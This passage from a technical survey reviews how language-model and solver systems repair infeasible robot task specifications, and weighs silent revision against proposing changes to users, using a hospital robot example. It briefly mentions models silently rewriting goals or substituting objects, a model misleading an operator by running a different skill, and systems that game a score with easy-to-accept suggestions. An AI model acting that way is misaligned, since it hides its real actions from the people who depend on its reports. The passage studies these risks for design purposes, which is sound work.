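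Ping and colleagues report neither a success rate for repairs over a set of tasks nor a comparison with fixed weights, and they don't name the model that chooses what to change. They flew a real DJI Matrice 300 RTK drone, which searched three areas within 60 seconds while avoiding five no-fly zones, but that task was feasible from the start, so the flight didn't use the repair method. Their central claim, that a model's choice fits the user's intent better than fixed weights do, is still untested. One could test it by giving people infeasible instructions, asking which change they would accept, and counting how often each method's choice matches theirs.

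Solvers without a language model have also improved. *A Geometric Decision Procedure for STL Feasibility and Repair* (2026) presents a procedure that finds the requirement that fails, then lengthens an "eventually" window or shortens an "always" window, one change at a time. It can therefore extend the linen deadline directly, which the published steps of Ghosh and colleagues could not do. Under an assumption about the controller, its certificate also holds at every instant, whereas many planners check a path only at intervals. The drone can fly 5 metres between its planner's once-a-second checks, so a path could pass every check and still cut the corner of an obstacle. However, the procedure does not have access to the wording of the request, so it cannot take the words "or so" into account when choosing what to change.

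### Letting the model rewrite the goal

*Context Matters! Relaxing Goals with LLMs for Feasible 3D Scene Planning* (Musumeci, Brienza and colleagues, 2025) describes ContextMatters, a system in which a language model rewrites the goal itself instead of picking between two options. The system plans household and office tasks such as setting a table or doing the laundry. It takes a task written in English and a *scene graph*, a structured record of the rooms and the objects in them. A classical planner produces the plan from input in PDDL, a standard language for listing the objects, the actions with their conditions and effects, and the goal.

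The model can revise a goal in two ways. *Goal shifting* substitutes other objects from the scene, such as a mug for a missing glass. *Goal relaxation* breaks the goal into steps and removes restrictions that are only implied. This resembles a relaxation in the strict sense, but no program tests whether everything that satisfied the old goal also satisfies the new one. Musumeci and colleagues also allow a relaxed goal to be "more comprehensive", which might demand more of the robot.

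The two moves come last in a loop:

1. The model writes the planning problem in PDDL from the goal and the scene graph.
2. The planner looks for a plan. If it finds none, a validator reports errors and the model corrects the problem, up to four times.
3. If there is a plan, a program checks that every object in it exists in the scene.
4. If there is still no usable plan, the model shifts and relaxes the goal, and the loop starts again, up to four times.

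It makes sense to correct the description before changing the goal, but a failure in step 2 shows only that no plan exists for the problem as the model described it. If the description is still wrong after four corrections, the model will relax a goal that the robot could have achieved in full. OpenAI's GPT-4o, the model in these experiments, often mistakenly added a relation between connected rooms that the hand-written planning files don't contain, especially in tasks about emptying and moving office containers. The success rate for those tasks was 41%, compared with 75% to 97% for the other four kinds.

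The system does not assign weights to different changes either. It measures distance from the original goal by the number of rewrites, so a rewrite that swaps one glass counts the same as one that gives up half the place settings. The loop stops at the first goal for which it finds a usable plan, so the revision need not be minimal by any measure a user would recognise.

Musumeci and colleagues tested the system on 75 tasks in four simulated homes. They made some impossible to complete with the available objects. In one set of runs, the model also wrote the *domain*, the part of the PDDL files that defines the actions. In the other, the researchers supplied it.

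| Share of tasks | Model writes the domain | Domain supplied |
|---|---|---|
| The planner finds a plan | 81.9% | 77.8% |
| All objects in the plan also exist | 72.2% | 73.6% |
| The model also judges the task possible | 45.8% | 50.0% |

They compared it with their own reimplementation of DELTA, an earlier system that combines a language model with a planner but can't change the goal. None of DELTA's plans passed the check that all objects exist. This is better evidence for the value of feeding errors back to the model than for the value of relaxing goals, because DELTA does neither.

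The last row of the table comes from an extra test in which Musumeci and colleagues asked the model whether each task was possible with the available objects, and counted every task it judged impossible as a failure. This removed about a third of the successes. The drop is hard to interpret because some tasks were impossible by design, and the system is meant to plan for a nearby goal in those cases. But the higher figures don't measure whether the nearby goal was any good. If a robot had to mop the floor but had no mop, it would score a success for wiping the floor with a cloth, and also for picking up the rubbish if the model reduced the goal to that.

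Musumeci and colleagues acknowledge that their method can attempt impossible tasks, either by relaxing the objective or by settling for an inadequate solution. They leave the detection of altogether impossible tasks to future work. They also mention that the model occasionally invents objects or relations.

### Should a robot swap objects?

*Action Sequence Transfer via LLMs for Heterogeneous Environments* (autumn 2026) describes a system that transfers a robot's activity from one home to another. A language model replaces missing objects with similar ones to preserve the activity's purpose. For example, to cook a steak in the second kitchen, the robot uses a pot and salt in place of things that only the first kitchen had.

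*CarryOn* (2026) describes a robot assistant whose prompt forbids the model to substitute another object for the target, even if the target is out of view or harder to handle than an alternative. The robot should look for the target first. The reason given in the prompt is that nobody can undo an action on the wrong object, whereas a report that the object was not found comes quickly and is easy to correct. If no skill does what the user wants, the model must return an empty plan and name what is missing. Running a different skill because it seems to help would mislead the operator, who takes the model's reply as a description of what the robot did.

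Whether a robot may substitute a similar object should depend on the object. A hospital robot should never bring a similar medicine instead of the one requested, but nobody would mind if it brought a different linen trolley. Somebody therefore has to mark which objects are interchangeable.

Scoring has also become more informative. *OntoPlan* (2026) sorts responses to 10 infeasible instructions into four groups: requests for clarification, plans for the wrong object or goal, plans that fail in execution, and no plan. The second group could include plans for an altered goal, which ContextMatters can count as successes. *Evidence-Gated Task and Motion Planning with Vision-Language Models* (2026) tests a system on a recipe that needs a carrot in a kitchen without one. It measures how often the system halts and how often it keeps trying to process the missing carrot. It also reports false halts,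 because otherwise a robot that always stopped would get a perfect score.

### Naming the part that fails

*Reachability-based Temporal Logic Verification for Reliable LLM-guided Human-Autonomy Teaming* (Choi, Pant and colleagues, 2026) gives the language model a smaller role. The model translates an instruction into STL, and a program called the *STL feasibility filter* checks whether the task is feasible. If it isn't, the model explains why to the operator and suggests a change.

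The filter splits the formula into parts joined by "and". For each part, it computes the set of all starting states from which the robot can satisfy that part despite any disturbance within an assumed range. This calculation accounts for the robot's speed and the obstacles on the map. If the robot's actual starting state is outside the set, that part is infeasible. Because the filter tests the parts separately, it can identify the one that fails.

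Choi and colleagues tested this by deliberately changing a drone's task so that the drone had to be in two distant regions at the same time. The filter identified the altered part. The model then generated a message for the operator, which explained that the regions were too far apart and suggested visiting them separately or removing one. Nothing checks such a suggestion until the operator submits a new command.

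In another test, a driverless school bus leaves at 8:30 and has 30 minutes to visit three stops. It can't reach the third in time because a school zone on the way is closed from 8 to 9. GPT-4o rated the mission feasible, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 4 rated it challenging but potentially feasible. The filter rejected all three models' formulas. The test covers only one mission, and much stronger models have come out since, but a proof of infeasibility is still more reliable than a model's judgment.

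The filter can't check whether the formula matches the operator's instruction. The instruction for the bus places the first obstacle from 3 to 5 on the vertical axis, but GPT-4o's formula starts it at 4. A bus that followed the formula could drive through part of the obstacle.

Testing the parts one at a time can miss a conflict because, as Choi and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote, two parts may each be feasible when the pair is not. Suppose the hospital robot has 12 minutes instead of 10 for both deliveries. It can bring the medicine to A in 4 minutes, and it can drive straight to B by the dry route in 12. Each delivery passes on its own, but the two together take 13 minutes. The planner would then find the conflict that the filter missed, and the model would have no failed part to explain.

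Splitting can also change the task. To break up an "until", the filter replaces "stay out of this area until you reach the goal" with "never enter this area, and reach the goal". Every path that satisfies the new version satisfies the old one, but the reverse isn't true. In the hospital task, the rule that no linen may reach B before the medicine reaches A becomes a rule that no linen may reach B at all, which contradicts the instruction to deliver linen there. When the stricter version causes no such conflict, it can save time, as in one drone mission where it cut planning from 286 seconds to 41.

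*ViTL* (2026), a navigation system, detects infeasible tasks with an automaton. It rejects a command as contradictory if no path through the automaton leads to acceptance, and it declares the task infeasible during the trip if every remaining path needs a target that the robot has failed to reach. However, it applies constraints only to places where the robot stops, so the hospital robot could drive through the wet corridor on its way somewhere else and still satisfy "never C".

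### New skills for the same goal

All these systems leave the robot's abilities unchanged. Another approach is to keep the goal and change what the robot can do, which Göbelbecker and colleagues had ruled out because the search would be too large. In *Physically-Feasible Repair of Reactive, Linear Temporal Logic-based, High-Level Tasks*, Pacheck and Kress-Gazit (2022) made the search manageable without a language model by modifying skills the robot already has.

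A *skill* in their work is a movement with a set of states it can start in, a set it passes through and a set it ends in. When the task is infeasible, the program changes one of these sets to bring the robot closer to being able to guarantee the task. It then tries to produce a real movement that fits the change. If that fails, it forbids the change and looks for another. The user's safety rules are hard constraints throughout, and the user can limit how skills may change. The program picks at random among the permitted changes rather than looking for the smallest.

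The demonstration used Baxter, a two-armed robot that had to move a block back and forth across a table without passing over a phone in the middle. Its existing left-to-right skill went over the phone. The program first suggested passing behind the phone and found a path for the block, but the arm would have hit the robot's own body. It then suggested passing in front, which worked. A slack-based repair could have shrunk the forbidden area around the phone instead.

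A related option is to change the robot's surroundings. In *Making Infeasible Tasks Feasible* (2026), a robot places movable blocks to bridge otherwise impassable gaps between surfaces. A planner drafts a list of placements, and a second program looks for workable robot positions and drop-off points. If it finds none, the planner drafts a new list. The draft doesn't have to be feasible, so a language model could write it.

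Meng, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *INPROVF*, use a language model in this way to invent skills. Their system runs when an event breaks one of the specification's assumptions. In one example, a factory robot carries cups between two tables. The specification assumes that a cup becomes full or empty only on a table, and it forbids empty cups in one area. The cup becomes empty while the robot is carrying it to that area. The robot is not allowed to continue, and it has no skill for turning back from where it is.

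INPROVF repairs this in four steps:

1. A model describes the workspace and the robot's current controller in plain English.
2. The model reads this description together with the task and the unexpected event, and proposes new skills in a fixed format.
3. A program checks the format. It then adds the skills to the specification, weakens the broken assumption so that it allows for what happened, and tests whether a controller can guarantee the task.
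4. If the test fails, the program works out from the environment's counterstrategy which rule a new skill breaks or which goal remains out of reach. It tells the model in English, and the model tries again, up to five times.

Weakening the assumption makes the task harder because the robot has to succeed in more situations, and the new skills have to make up for that. In the cup example, one proposal failed the test because it drove the robot into a region with a traffic cone, and another failed because the empty cup would never get back to its table. A skill that works takes the robot back the way it came, so it can put the cup down and wait for a refill.

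Using OpenAI's o1-preview, Meng and colleagues tried 12 such events in a factory, a larger version of the factory, a laundry and an emergency room, running each event three times.

| Version | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Full system | 97.2% (35 of 36) |
| Without feedback from the checks | 72.2% |
| Without the plain-English descriptions | 55.6% |

The researchers also ran their earlier method, which searches for new skills without a language model. In the small factory it took 144 seconds on average, compared with 92 for INPROVF. In the three larger settings it never finished within the 3,000-second limit. On one event they let it run for more than five hours, until the computer ran out of memory. The small factory has 37 yes-or-no variables and the others have 64 to 79, and each extra variable can double the number of states. INPROVF avoids this search by having the model suggest changes,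 and checking a suggestion takes much less time than going through all the possibilities.

Meng and colleagues point out that 12 events is a small number, that no standard benchmark exists, and that the comparison of running times is not quite fair, since the model ran on heavily optimised graphics processors and the older method on an ordinary one. Another weakness is that the checks cover only format and logic, so they show that the task is feasible provided the robot can perform the new skill as described. Pacheck and Kress-Gazit also tested the movement itself and found that Baxter's arm would hit its body.

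### What the solver can still vouch for

| System | What the language model decides | What other software computes or checks | What remains unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ping and colleagues | Time or predicate, for each conflict | The size of the change, and a path for the revised formula | Whether the user would accept that kind of change |
| Musumeci and colleagues | The new goal and the description of the planning problem | A plan for that description, using objects that exist | Whether the new goal serves the original purpose |
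| Choi and colleagues | The translation, the explanation and the suggested change | Each part of the formula separately, then a path for the whole | Whether the formula matches the instruction |
| Pacheck and Kress-Gazit | Nothing (no model) | The changed skill, in logic and in movement | Whether a smaller change would do |
| Meng and colleagues | The new skills | Whether the skills make the task feasible | Whether the robot can perform them |

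A proposed new skill is easier to check than a proposed new goal. When the model invents a skill, the solver can test it against the user's original goals and safety rules, so a bad guess does no harm beyond requiring another round. If the model rewrites the goal instead, the solver can only test the plan against the rewritten goal, and a flawless plan to deliver the linen to the wrong ward would pass. *From Natural Language Intent to Executable Control* (2026) uses the easier kind of check, testing model-written plans for contradictions with a formal specification before it computes any movements. It returns the diagnosis to the model for another attempt, and finds that more informative diagnoses make the next attempt more effective.

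Ping and colleagues limit the problem by letting the model choose only between relaxing the time and relaxing the predicate. At worst, it relaxes the wrong one, within requirements that the designers had already opened to revision. This also means it can never propose desk D. ContextMatters might well propose it, but users would have to trust it not to propose something worse.

One possible compromise builds on the edit systems of Kamale and colleagues. A language model could draft the list of permitted substitutions and penalties from the nurse's instruction and the map of the hospital, including desk D. The planner could then search for the permitted version with the lowest penalty, treating the corridor rule as a hard constraint. The planner would guarantee that the robot reaches D on time and stays out of C, but not that the nurse wants her linen at D.

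*A Negotiation-Aware Hybrid LLM Framework for Intent Interpretation and Service Discovery* (2026) describes a system that matches user requests to software services. For every conflict, a language model drafts at least one way to relax the request, favouring the smallest change that works, and the system asks the user which to apply.

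## Whether a language model should put the change to the user

A robot given an infeasible task can respond in three ways. It can revise the task and proceed without asking, as ContextMatters and Ping and colleagues' drone system do. It can propose a revision and wait for the user's consent. Or it can explain why the task is infeasible and leave the user to rewrite it, as the "Sorry Dave" system does.

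Proceeding without asking makes most sense when nobody can answer in time, or when a wrong guess would do less harm than the interruption. The nurse would probably not want to be interrupted about linen that will be 20 seconds late.

A proposal is useful when the program can work out the details of a change but only the user can judge its value. For example, the planner can compute that desk D is 5 minutes from ward A, while the nurse knows whether anyone will pick up linen at the desk. If someone will, she only has to approve the proposal.

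An explanation lets the user think of changes that aren't among the program's options. A nurse who learns that the wet corridor is the problem may send someone to dry the floor.

### Negotiating over a dive

Programs proposed revisions to users long before language models could. *Continuously Relaxing Over-Constrained Conditional Temporal Problems through Generalized Conflict Learning and Resolution* (Yu and Williams, 2013) presents an algorithm that lists the best ways to relax an impossible schedule, starting with the one the user should like most. The algorithm finds a conflict between time limits, then either moves the limits just far enough to resolve it or switches to another option, such as a different site to visit.

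A later article by Yu, Williams and colleagues (2017), *Resolving Over-Constrained Temporal Problems with Uncertainty through Conflict-Directed Relaxation*, shows a user negotiating with the algorithm. They worked with ocean scientists who send robots to survey the sea floor. In their example, a scientist called Rich has an underwater vehicle for three hours. He wants to survey one of two asphalt mounds and then one of three methane seeps. Each site earns points, and each change to a time limit loses some. His favourite pair, mound B and seep Y, needs at least 81 minutes of travel and 110 minutes of surveying, which is 11 minutes more than he has.

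| What Rich has ruled out | Sites proposed | Changes proposed | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | B and Y | 6 minutes less at B, mission 5 minutes longer | 171.5 |
| A longer mission | B and X | 2.5 minutes less at B, 2.5 less at X | 169.25 |
| Also, less than 44 minutes at B | B and Y | 1 minute less at B, 10 less at Y | 169 |

The first proposal splits the 11 minutes between extending the mission and shortening the survey at B because of how the two penalties grow. Shortening the survey loses 1 point a minute, while extending the mission loses 0.1 times the square of the extra minutes. Adding a little time to the mission therefore loses fewer points than cutting the same time from the survey until the extension reaches 5 minutes, and more after that.

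Each refusal becomes a new constraint, so the next proposal can't repeat the refused change. The refusals also correct the numbers Rich supplied at the start. By those numbers, a 5-minute extension lost only 2.5 points, yet he ruled out any extension.

A change that the user approves can harm someone else. The vehicle has to be back within three hours because another scientist's mission starts then. The penalties describe only Rich's preferences, so if he had accepted the first proposal, his colleague would have started late without having any say.

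### Explaining the conflict and leaving the choice

The best evidence for explaining comes from *Evaluating Plan-Property Dependencies* (Eifler, Brandao and colleagues, 2022). The study gave paid online participants planning tasks in which not all the goals could be met. In one task, a parent has an afternoon for shopping, sports, music lessons and so on. Participants picked some goals, saw a plan that met them, and tried again with other goals. Half could also ask why a plan left out a particular goal, and the program named the goals they would have to give up for it.

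Each goal was worth a fixed number of points, and participants earned a bonus for a high total. Each of the three tasks had 100 participants, 50 with explanations and 50 without. Every participant had up to half an hour to plan.

| Task | Minimal conflicts | Advantage of the group with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Parent's afternoon | 25 | Significant throughout |
| Parcel delivery | 37 | Significant from 15 minutes onwards |
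| Mars rover | 102 | Not significant |

The explanations helped least on the rover task, which had the most conflicts. Practice seems to matter there, because people who had already used the tool on another task did better than newcomers.

The comparison is somewhat biased towards explanations, because Eifler and colleagues excluded people in the explanation group who never asked a question but had no equivalent way to remove less curious people from the other group. Some of the explanation group's advantage may therefore come from having more curious people in it. The volunteers also knew exactly how many points each goal was worth, whereas a nurse may have to work out what matters to her while she reads the explanation.

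*User-friendly explanations for constraint programming* notes that an explanation narrows the search to a set of relevant constraints but can't identify exactly which one to remove. The user still has to work that out. Asking for an explanation can also be hard. In a pilot study reported by Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues (2026) in *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation*, people often struggled to think of questions, so they used the explanations less than intended.

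Their remedy is to put language models between the user and the planner. One model suggests questions, and others translate the user's question into logic and the planner's answer into English. If a parent asks how to find time to cook dinner, the planner computes which goal the parent would have to drop, and the model's reply is that the parent would need to cancel the sports match. Because the planner computes the conflicts, the models don't have to work out the answer, though they can still mistranslate it. The reply is very close to a proposal, since the parent only has to agree to it.

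### A solver finds the conflict, a model suggests the edit

Hao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Can Solve Real-World Planning Rigorously with Formal Verification Tools*, built a system that makes such proposals for travel plans. It works as follows:

1. A language model turns the request into code for a solver, which either finds a plan or proves that none exists.
2. If there is no plan, the solver returns an unsatisfiable core, such as "no valid flight for the first leg".
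3. The model looks up facts that bear on the problem, for example which cities do have flights that day, and suggests a change.
4. The user accepts, refuses, states a preference or proposes a different change.
5. After a refusal, the model makes another suggestion. Once the two agree, it edits the code and the solver tries again.

Hao and colleagues tested this with GPT-4 and simulated users on 39 impossible requests for a Christmas trip. One simulated user agreed to everything, and each of the others refused to change one kind of requirement. The table shows how often the system reached a feasible plan within 10 rounds.

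| Simulated user | Full system | User gives no reason for refusing | No solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees to everything | 89.7% | not applicable | 25.6% |
| Won't change the budget | 59.0% | 59.0% | 20.5% |
| Won't give up non-stop flights | 84.6% | 79.5% | 28.2% |
| Won't change the airline | 64.1% | 61.5% | 20.5% |
| Won't change the kinds of attraction | 89.7% | 79.5% | 23.1% |
| Won't change the cities | 84.6% | 74.4% | 33.3% |

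The solver makes by far the largest difference. Without it, the model suggests all its changes at once and nothing checks them, so even the user who agrees to everything gets a workable trip only a quarter of the time.

Having users explain their refusals helps less. Hao and colleagues report a benefit of 7.8 percentage points, but their average for the full system includes the user who agrees to everything, while the average they compare it with leaves that user out. Across the five users who sometimes refuse, the benefit is 5.6 points. On a second set of 12 requests, it is about 12 points, or one or two requests per user.

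These figures measure whether the conversation ended in a feasible plan, not whether anyone would have liked the plan. By this measure, a user who agrees to everything is close to ideal, and a system tuned to raise the score could do so by making suggestions that are easy to accept. The simulated users also knew from the start what they would never give up, while Rich discovered his limits by reading proposals.

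### The nearest goal the robot can reach safely

A robot may also fail at a task that looks possible. For example, a robot arm can find a bowl, reach for it and drop it. *Robots that Suggest Safe Alternatives* (Jeong, Chen and Bajcsy, 2024) describes SALT, a system that predicts such failures and suggests another goal before the robot moves. *Resolving Over-Constrained Conditional Temporal Problems Using Semantically Similar Alternatives* (Yu, Shen and colleagues, 2016) had already brought similar alternatives into schedule negotiation.

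SALT starts with a robot that has learned a skill from demonstrations. For a robot in state s with goal g, it estimates a *reach-avoid value*

V(s, g) = min over t of max{ l(t), highest h up to time t }

Here l(t) is zero or less when the robot has reached the goal at time t, and h is above zero whenever there has been a failure, such as a collision or a dropped object. V is therefore zero or less only if the robot reaches the goal without failing first.

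For the hospital robot, let h be its depth in metres inside corridor C, with negative values when it is outside. If the robot drives to ward B through the corridor and gets 1 metre inside, the highest h is 1, so V is at least 1 even though the robot arrives. If it takes the dry route and never comes within 2 metres of C, the highest h is −2 or lower, and V drops to zero or less as soon as the robot reaches the ward.

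When the requested goal g₀ has a value above zero, SALT looks for

the goal g that minimises d(g, g₀), subject to V(s, g) ≤ 0

where d measures how different two goals are for the user's purpose. With a few objects on a table, the program tries them all. With a continuous range of positions, it samples goals near the original and widens the search until one passes. It then asks the user whether the alternative will do.

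This is minimal revision by substitution, and its result depends on d, as the earlier methods' results depended on their weights. A brown bowl is a good replacement for a red one if the user wants soup, but not if the user is sorting the kitchen by colour. Jeong and colleagues compared several measures on ten kitchen objects, with a simulated person as the judge. A measure trained on that person's choices picked the best replacement in 12 of 15 cases, and GPT-4o did so in 9. When the task was sorting by colour, GPT-4o offered a white mug in place of a red one.

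Twenty people from university robotics labs looked at a table with a red mug, a red bowl and a brown bowl, and marked which replacements they would accept. SALT then ran from 1,000 random starting states for each requested object. With the trained measure or GPT-4o, its decisions matched people's answers in 70% to 100% of cases, including those where the robot could safely fetch the requested object and needed no replacement. A simpler measure, based on the similarity of written descriptions, matched their answers only 2% of the time when the robot had to replace the red bowl for someone who wanted soup.

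When the request was for the red mug and the purpose was to drink soup, 35% of the 20 people wanted neither bowl. A robot that proceeded with the nearest safe goal would be wrong for these users, however it measured similarity, because they wanted no substitute. It could learn this by asking. But the people marked their answers in advance, so the test doesn't show how they would react to a robot that was waiting for a reply.

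The estimate of V can also be wrong. On 1,000 difficult cases near the boundary between success and failure, the robot arm failed in about 17% of those that SALT had predicted would succeed. The robot may therefore still fail at an alternative the user has accepted.

### Do models know what people would give up?

A model would have less reason to ask the user about a change if it could reliably tell which requirement the user cares about least. *AWARE-US* (Kurmaz, 2026) tests this with 122 searches of a car catalogue that return no results. Each search comes with a short description of an imaginary buyer, which GPT-5 wrote to fit a hidden list of weights for the requirements. The model interviews the buyer and chooses a requirement to drop. The choice is correct if that requirement has the lowest weight.

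The best result Kurmaz highlights is 56%, which Qwen3-8B, a small open model, scored on a fifth of the searches after training on the other four fifths. The same method scored 40% before training. The test fifth contains only about 25 searches, so the improvement amounts to four of them.

The results for untrained models are more informative, because they cover all the searches and Kurmaz reports them by type.

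| Type of search | Random choice | Best untrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Two requirements, either can go | 50% | 65.9% |
| Four requirements, any one can go | 25% | 55.0% |
| Four requirements, only one can go | 25% | 65.9% |

The last row tests little about preferences. If only one requirement can be dropped, a program that has recorded all four correctly can find it by trying each in turn, without knowing anything about the buyer. Many of the errors in that row must therefore come from misunderstanding the buyer's request. The other two rows do test judgement, and on them the models do better than chance but are wrong a third to almost half of the time.

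Kurmaz also built a solver-based baseline modelled on Hao and colleagues' system. It always found a search that returned cars, but it dropped the right requirement in at most 22% of cases, often below the rate expected from random choice. Kurmaz's explanation is that the smallest edit is not necessarily the one that matters least to the buyer. The baseline seems to have had no user who could refuse a change, so its score is evidence against letting a solver choose alone, but not against the conversations Hao and colleagues designed.

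The models had 8 or 9 billion parameters and searched for cars instead of controlling robots. The leading models of late 2026 are far more capable and would probably score higher. But GPT-5 wrote each description to reveal the buyer's priorities, which makes the test easier than real life in one respect. Even a better model has to guess if a request doesn't reveal what the user cares about most.

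### Letting the user say which rules are hard

Users can also state in advance what a program may change. *U-Define* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lets people write rules for a plan in ordinary English and label each one hard or soft. A language model writes three candidate plans. A model checker then tests every step of each plan against a formula to find broken hard rules, and another language model gives each plan up to five stars for the soft ones. An earlier version let people set the strictness of each rule on a slider, but they didn't know which number to choose.

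Twelve people planned a holiday, a wedding or a dinner party with four versions of the system. They found the version with both hard and soft rules more useful and satisfying than the version with only hard rules. They rated it about the same as the version with only soft rules, but needed fewer corrections with it.

Five of the twelve changed a rule from soft to hard after a plan broke it. Like Rich, they learned how much they cared about the rule by seeing it broken. The label a user gives a rule at the start is therefore a first guess, and a program that relaxes a soft constraint without telling the user takes away their chance to correct the label.

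People expected much more of the hard label. One participant called it a "deal breaker" when the system kept failing to check a single hard rule. U-Define doesn't quite meet that expectation, because it still shows plans that break hard rules, listing those with the fewest violations first. The translation into logic can also lose part of a rule. A requirement to give the cook a snack *during* the cooking became a formula that a snack at any time would satisfy.

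Six professionals, among them a construction superintendent and an accountant, relied mostly on hard rules and often left the soft ones blank. They couldn't recall all the rules they normally follow, because they follow them without thinking. The program doesn't know about a rule that the user forgot to enter, so labels can't replace questions.

### What asking costs

Some of a robot's questions will be unnecessary, and a robot that asks too often is a nuisance. Jeong and colleagues compared SALT with a monitor that stops and calls for help whenever five copies of the robot's controller disagree about what to do. With the robot arm, that monitor called for help in 60% of runs, and in more than half of those the robot would have succeeded. SALT raised the alarm in 26% of runs, and half of those alarms were unnecessary. But SALT missed failures in 12% of all runs, compared with 5% for the monitor.

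Slow answers from the program also discourage people. In U-Define, checking a plan against the hard rules took about three minutes, and people who had only hard rules made few attempts to improve their plans.

As a rough calculation, suppose a wrong revision wastes 5 minutes of the nurse's time and a question takes 20 seconds. If she always answers correctly, asking saves time on average whenever the model's guess has more than about a 7% chance of being wrong (20 seconds divided by 5 minutes). At the error rates Kurmaz measured, the robot should clearly ask.

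If she approves nine out of ten proposals without reading them and each question still takes 20 seconds, asking catches only a tenth of the mistakes, and the break-even point rises to 67%. How often people approve without reading therefore matters about as much as how well the model guesses. The experiments by Hao, Jeong and Kurmaz can't show how often people do this, or whether they tend to take the first option on a list, because none of the experiments had a real person read a proposal from the program and decide what to do.

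Waiting for an answer also takes time. The hospital robot can reach desk D at minute 9, so if it stands still for 2 minutes while the nurse decides, it can no longer reach D by the deadline. It can avoid this delay by asking as it sets out for ward A, where it has to take the medicine first whichever option she picks. That trip takes 4 minutes, and she has 5 minutes to reply before any option expires.

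The three policies can also work together. A nurse who has approved desk D in advance, as in the edit systems of Kamale and colleagues, doesn't need to hear about it each time. If she hasn't approved a change, the robot should propose it and wait for her answer. If it has nothing reasonable to propose, it should explain the conflict and stop.

### What a good proposal contains

A good proposal states the conflict first, so that the user can check whether the program missed a solution. Lee and colleagues found that people valued a plain list of the hard rules a plan had broken. Participants found the star ratings of little use, and one had seen five stars on a plan that broke hard rules.

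It should then offer several options. In the tests by Jeong and colleagues, the best replacement was usually among a measure's top three even when it wasn't first. *A Negotiation-Aware Hybrid LLM Framework for Intent Interpretation and Service Discovery* describes a convenient format in which the user sees the options for every conflict at once and picks one for each. The system then combines the choices and checks the result for new conflicts. This format can lead people to give up too much when conflicts overlap. For example, if a speed limit makes both the medicine and the linen late, raising it fixes both, but a user might raise it for the medicine and also accept late linen unnecessarily. Offering complete revisions, each resolving every conflict, avoids this.

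Each option needs to state the exact change and its consequence. "Relax the deadline" is too vague to approve. "3 minutes later" is better, but the nurse also needs to know whether the delay will make the robot late for its next errand. Lee and colleagues likewise recommend showing how each suggested change would affect the plan.

The hospital robot's whole message could be: "The linen can't reach ward B within 10 minutes without crossing the wet corridor. I can bring it to B at minute 13, leave it at desk D at minute 9, or keep it on board. The medicine will reach ward A at minute 4 whichever you choose. Desk D is possible only if you reply by minute 5."

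## How a suggested relaxation can weaken a safety rule

None of the options in the hospital robot's message sends it through the wet corridor, C. A planner that was allowed to revise the corridor rule would also have offered that route, because it would get both loads to the right wards in 8 minutes. Most revision methods evaluate changes by size, so they need separate instructions not to change the rules that protect people.

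A revision *weakens* a safety rule if the revised specification lets this robot do something the original rule forbade. Let R be the set of behaviours the robot can perform in its surroundings, φ′ the revised specification and ψ the original safety rule. The revision weakens ψ if some behaviour in R satisfies φ′ but violates ψ.

Relaxing a task is different from weakening a safety rule. Allowing three more minutes for the linen relaxes the task without changing the corridor rule. Replacing "stay out of corridor C" with "stay out of corridor E" is a substitution, and it weakens the rule because the new rule no longer keeps the robot out of C. Whether a change weakens a rule also depends on what the robot can do. Raising a speed limit from 2 to 3 metres per second weakens nothing if the robot's top speed is 1.5, but it could if the robot later gets a faster motor.

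Here ψ stands for the rule as the person meant it. The formula in the software is only a record of that rule and may cover less. A suggested relaxation can weaken the rule in at least six ways. The first two appear in published methods: the penalty for breaking a prohibition is no greater than for skipping an errand, or a protective limit is treated as a preference. The other four are inferences from published formulas and algorithms, and no one has observed these failures in those systems.

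### A prohibition at the price of an errand

The method of Kim and colleagues counts a deleted "avoid" literal the same as a deleted "visit" literal, so entering corridor C ties with skipping the linen. A language model can create a similar problem when it writes the optimisation program itself. *OptArgus* (2026), a system that looks for errors in such programs, calls this "softening a hard constraint". In its example, a chemical plant must never let the stock in a tank fall below a safety level S. The correct program requires I_t ≥ S, where I_t is the stock at time t. The faulty program leaves this out and minimises

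cost + λ × Σ max{0, S − I_t}

If λ is too small, the program lets the tank run low whenever the penalty is less than the production cost saved. The safety level still appears in the code, so a reviewer could easily miss that the program can violate it.

### Limits that protect someone

A formula doesn't record why a limit exists. Software that is allowed to extend deadlines will therefore extend the deadline for delivering insulin that a patient needs before lunch as readily as the deadline for delivering linen.

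In *Feasibility Restoration under Conflicting STL Specifications with Pareto-Optimal Refinement*, Wu and Lyu (2026) deliberately treat protective limits as negotiable. In their first simulation, a self-driving car is about to cross a junction when a pedestrian steps out, and an ambulance is close behind. The only non-negotiable requirement is to stay on the drivable surface. The negotiable ones are to reach the far side within 2 seconds, to stay at least 2 metres from the pedestrian and to stay at least 2 metres from the ambulance.

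When no plan satisfies every requirement, the program gives each negotiable one a slack variable and minimises the sum of the slacks. If every slack is in metres, coming 1 metre too close to the pedestrian counts the same as stopping 1 metre short of the goal. A slack of 2 removes the pedestrian's 2-metre clearance.

A second stage searches for less risky plans, whose total slack may exceed the minimum by up to 4. It estimates the risk to each road user as the probability of a collision times its severity times that road user's vulnerability. It discards any plan if another plan has a lower risk for one road user and no higher risk for the others. Of the remaining plans, it picks the one closest to what the car would normally do.

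The second simulation shows why the second stage is necessary. A runaway vehicle approaches from behind while the car waits at a red light. The minimal relaxation steers the car only slightly into the emergency lane, so the risk of a rear-end crash stays high. The second stage moves the car further into the lane. This breaks the traffic rule by more than the minimal relaxation does, but it is safer because it largely preserves the clearances from the runaway vehicle and a cyclist.

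In the risk formula, severity grows with the masses involved, so at the same speed and probability, hitting the 5,000 kg ambulance scores nearly six times as high as hitting the 70 kg pedestrian, even after the adjustment for vulnerability. Wu and Lyu keep the risks separate, which avoids the problem, but adding them up would mostly protect the ambulance.

The paper makes clearances negotiable because a car with too many hard constraints finds no plan and freezes. It cites news reports of robotaxis that blocked ambulances in San Francisco and Austin. Some clearance does have to be relaxed in an emergency where every option brings the car too close to somebody, but that doesn't explain why reaching the far side of the junction should be on the same list as the pedestrian's safety.

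### A deadline that outlasts the rule

A revision can also weaken a rule without changing it. The formula for Ping and colleagues' search-and-rescue flight needed no repair, but it shows how this could happen. The translator gave the searches and the avoidance rules the same 60-second window, with F[0,60] for each of the three search areas and G[0,60] for staying out of each no-fly zone.

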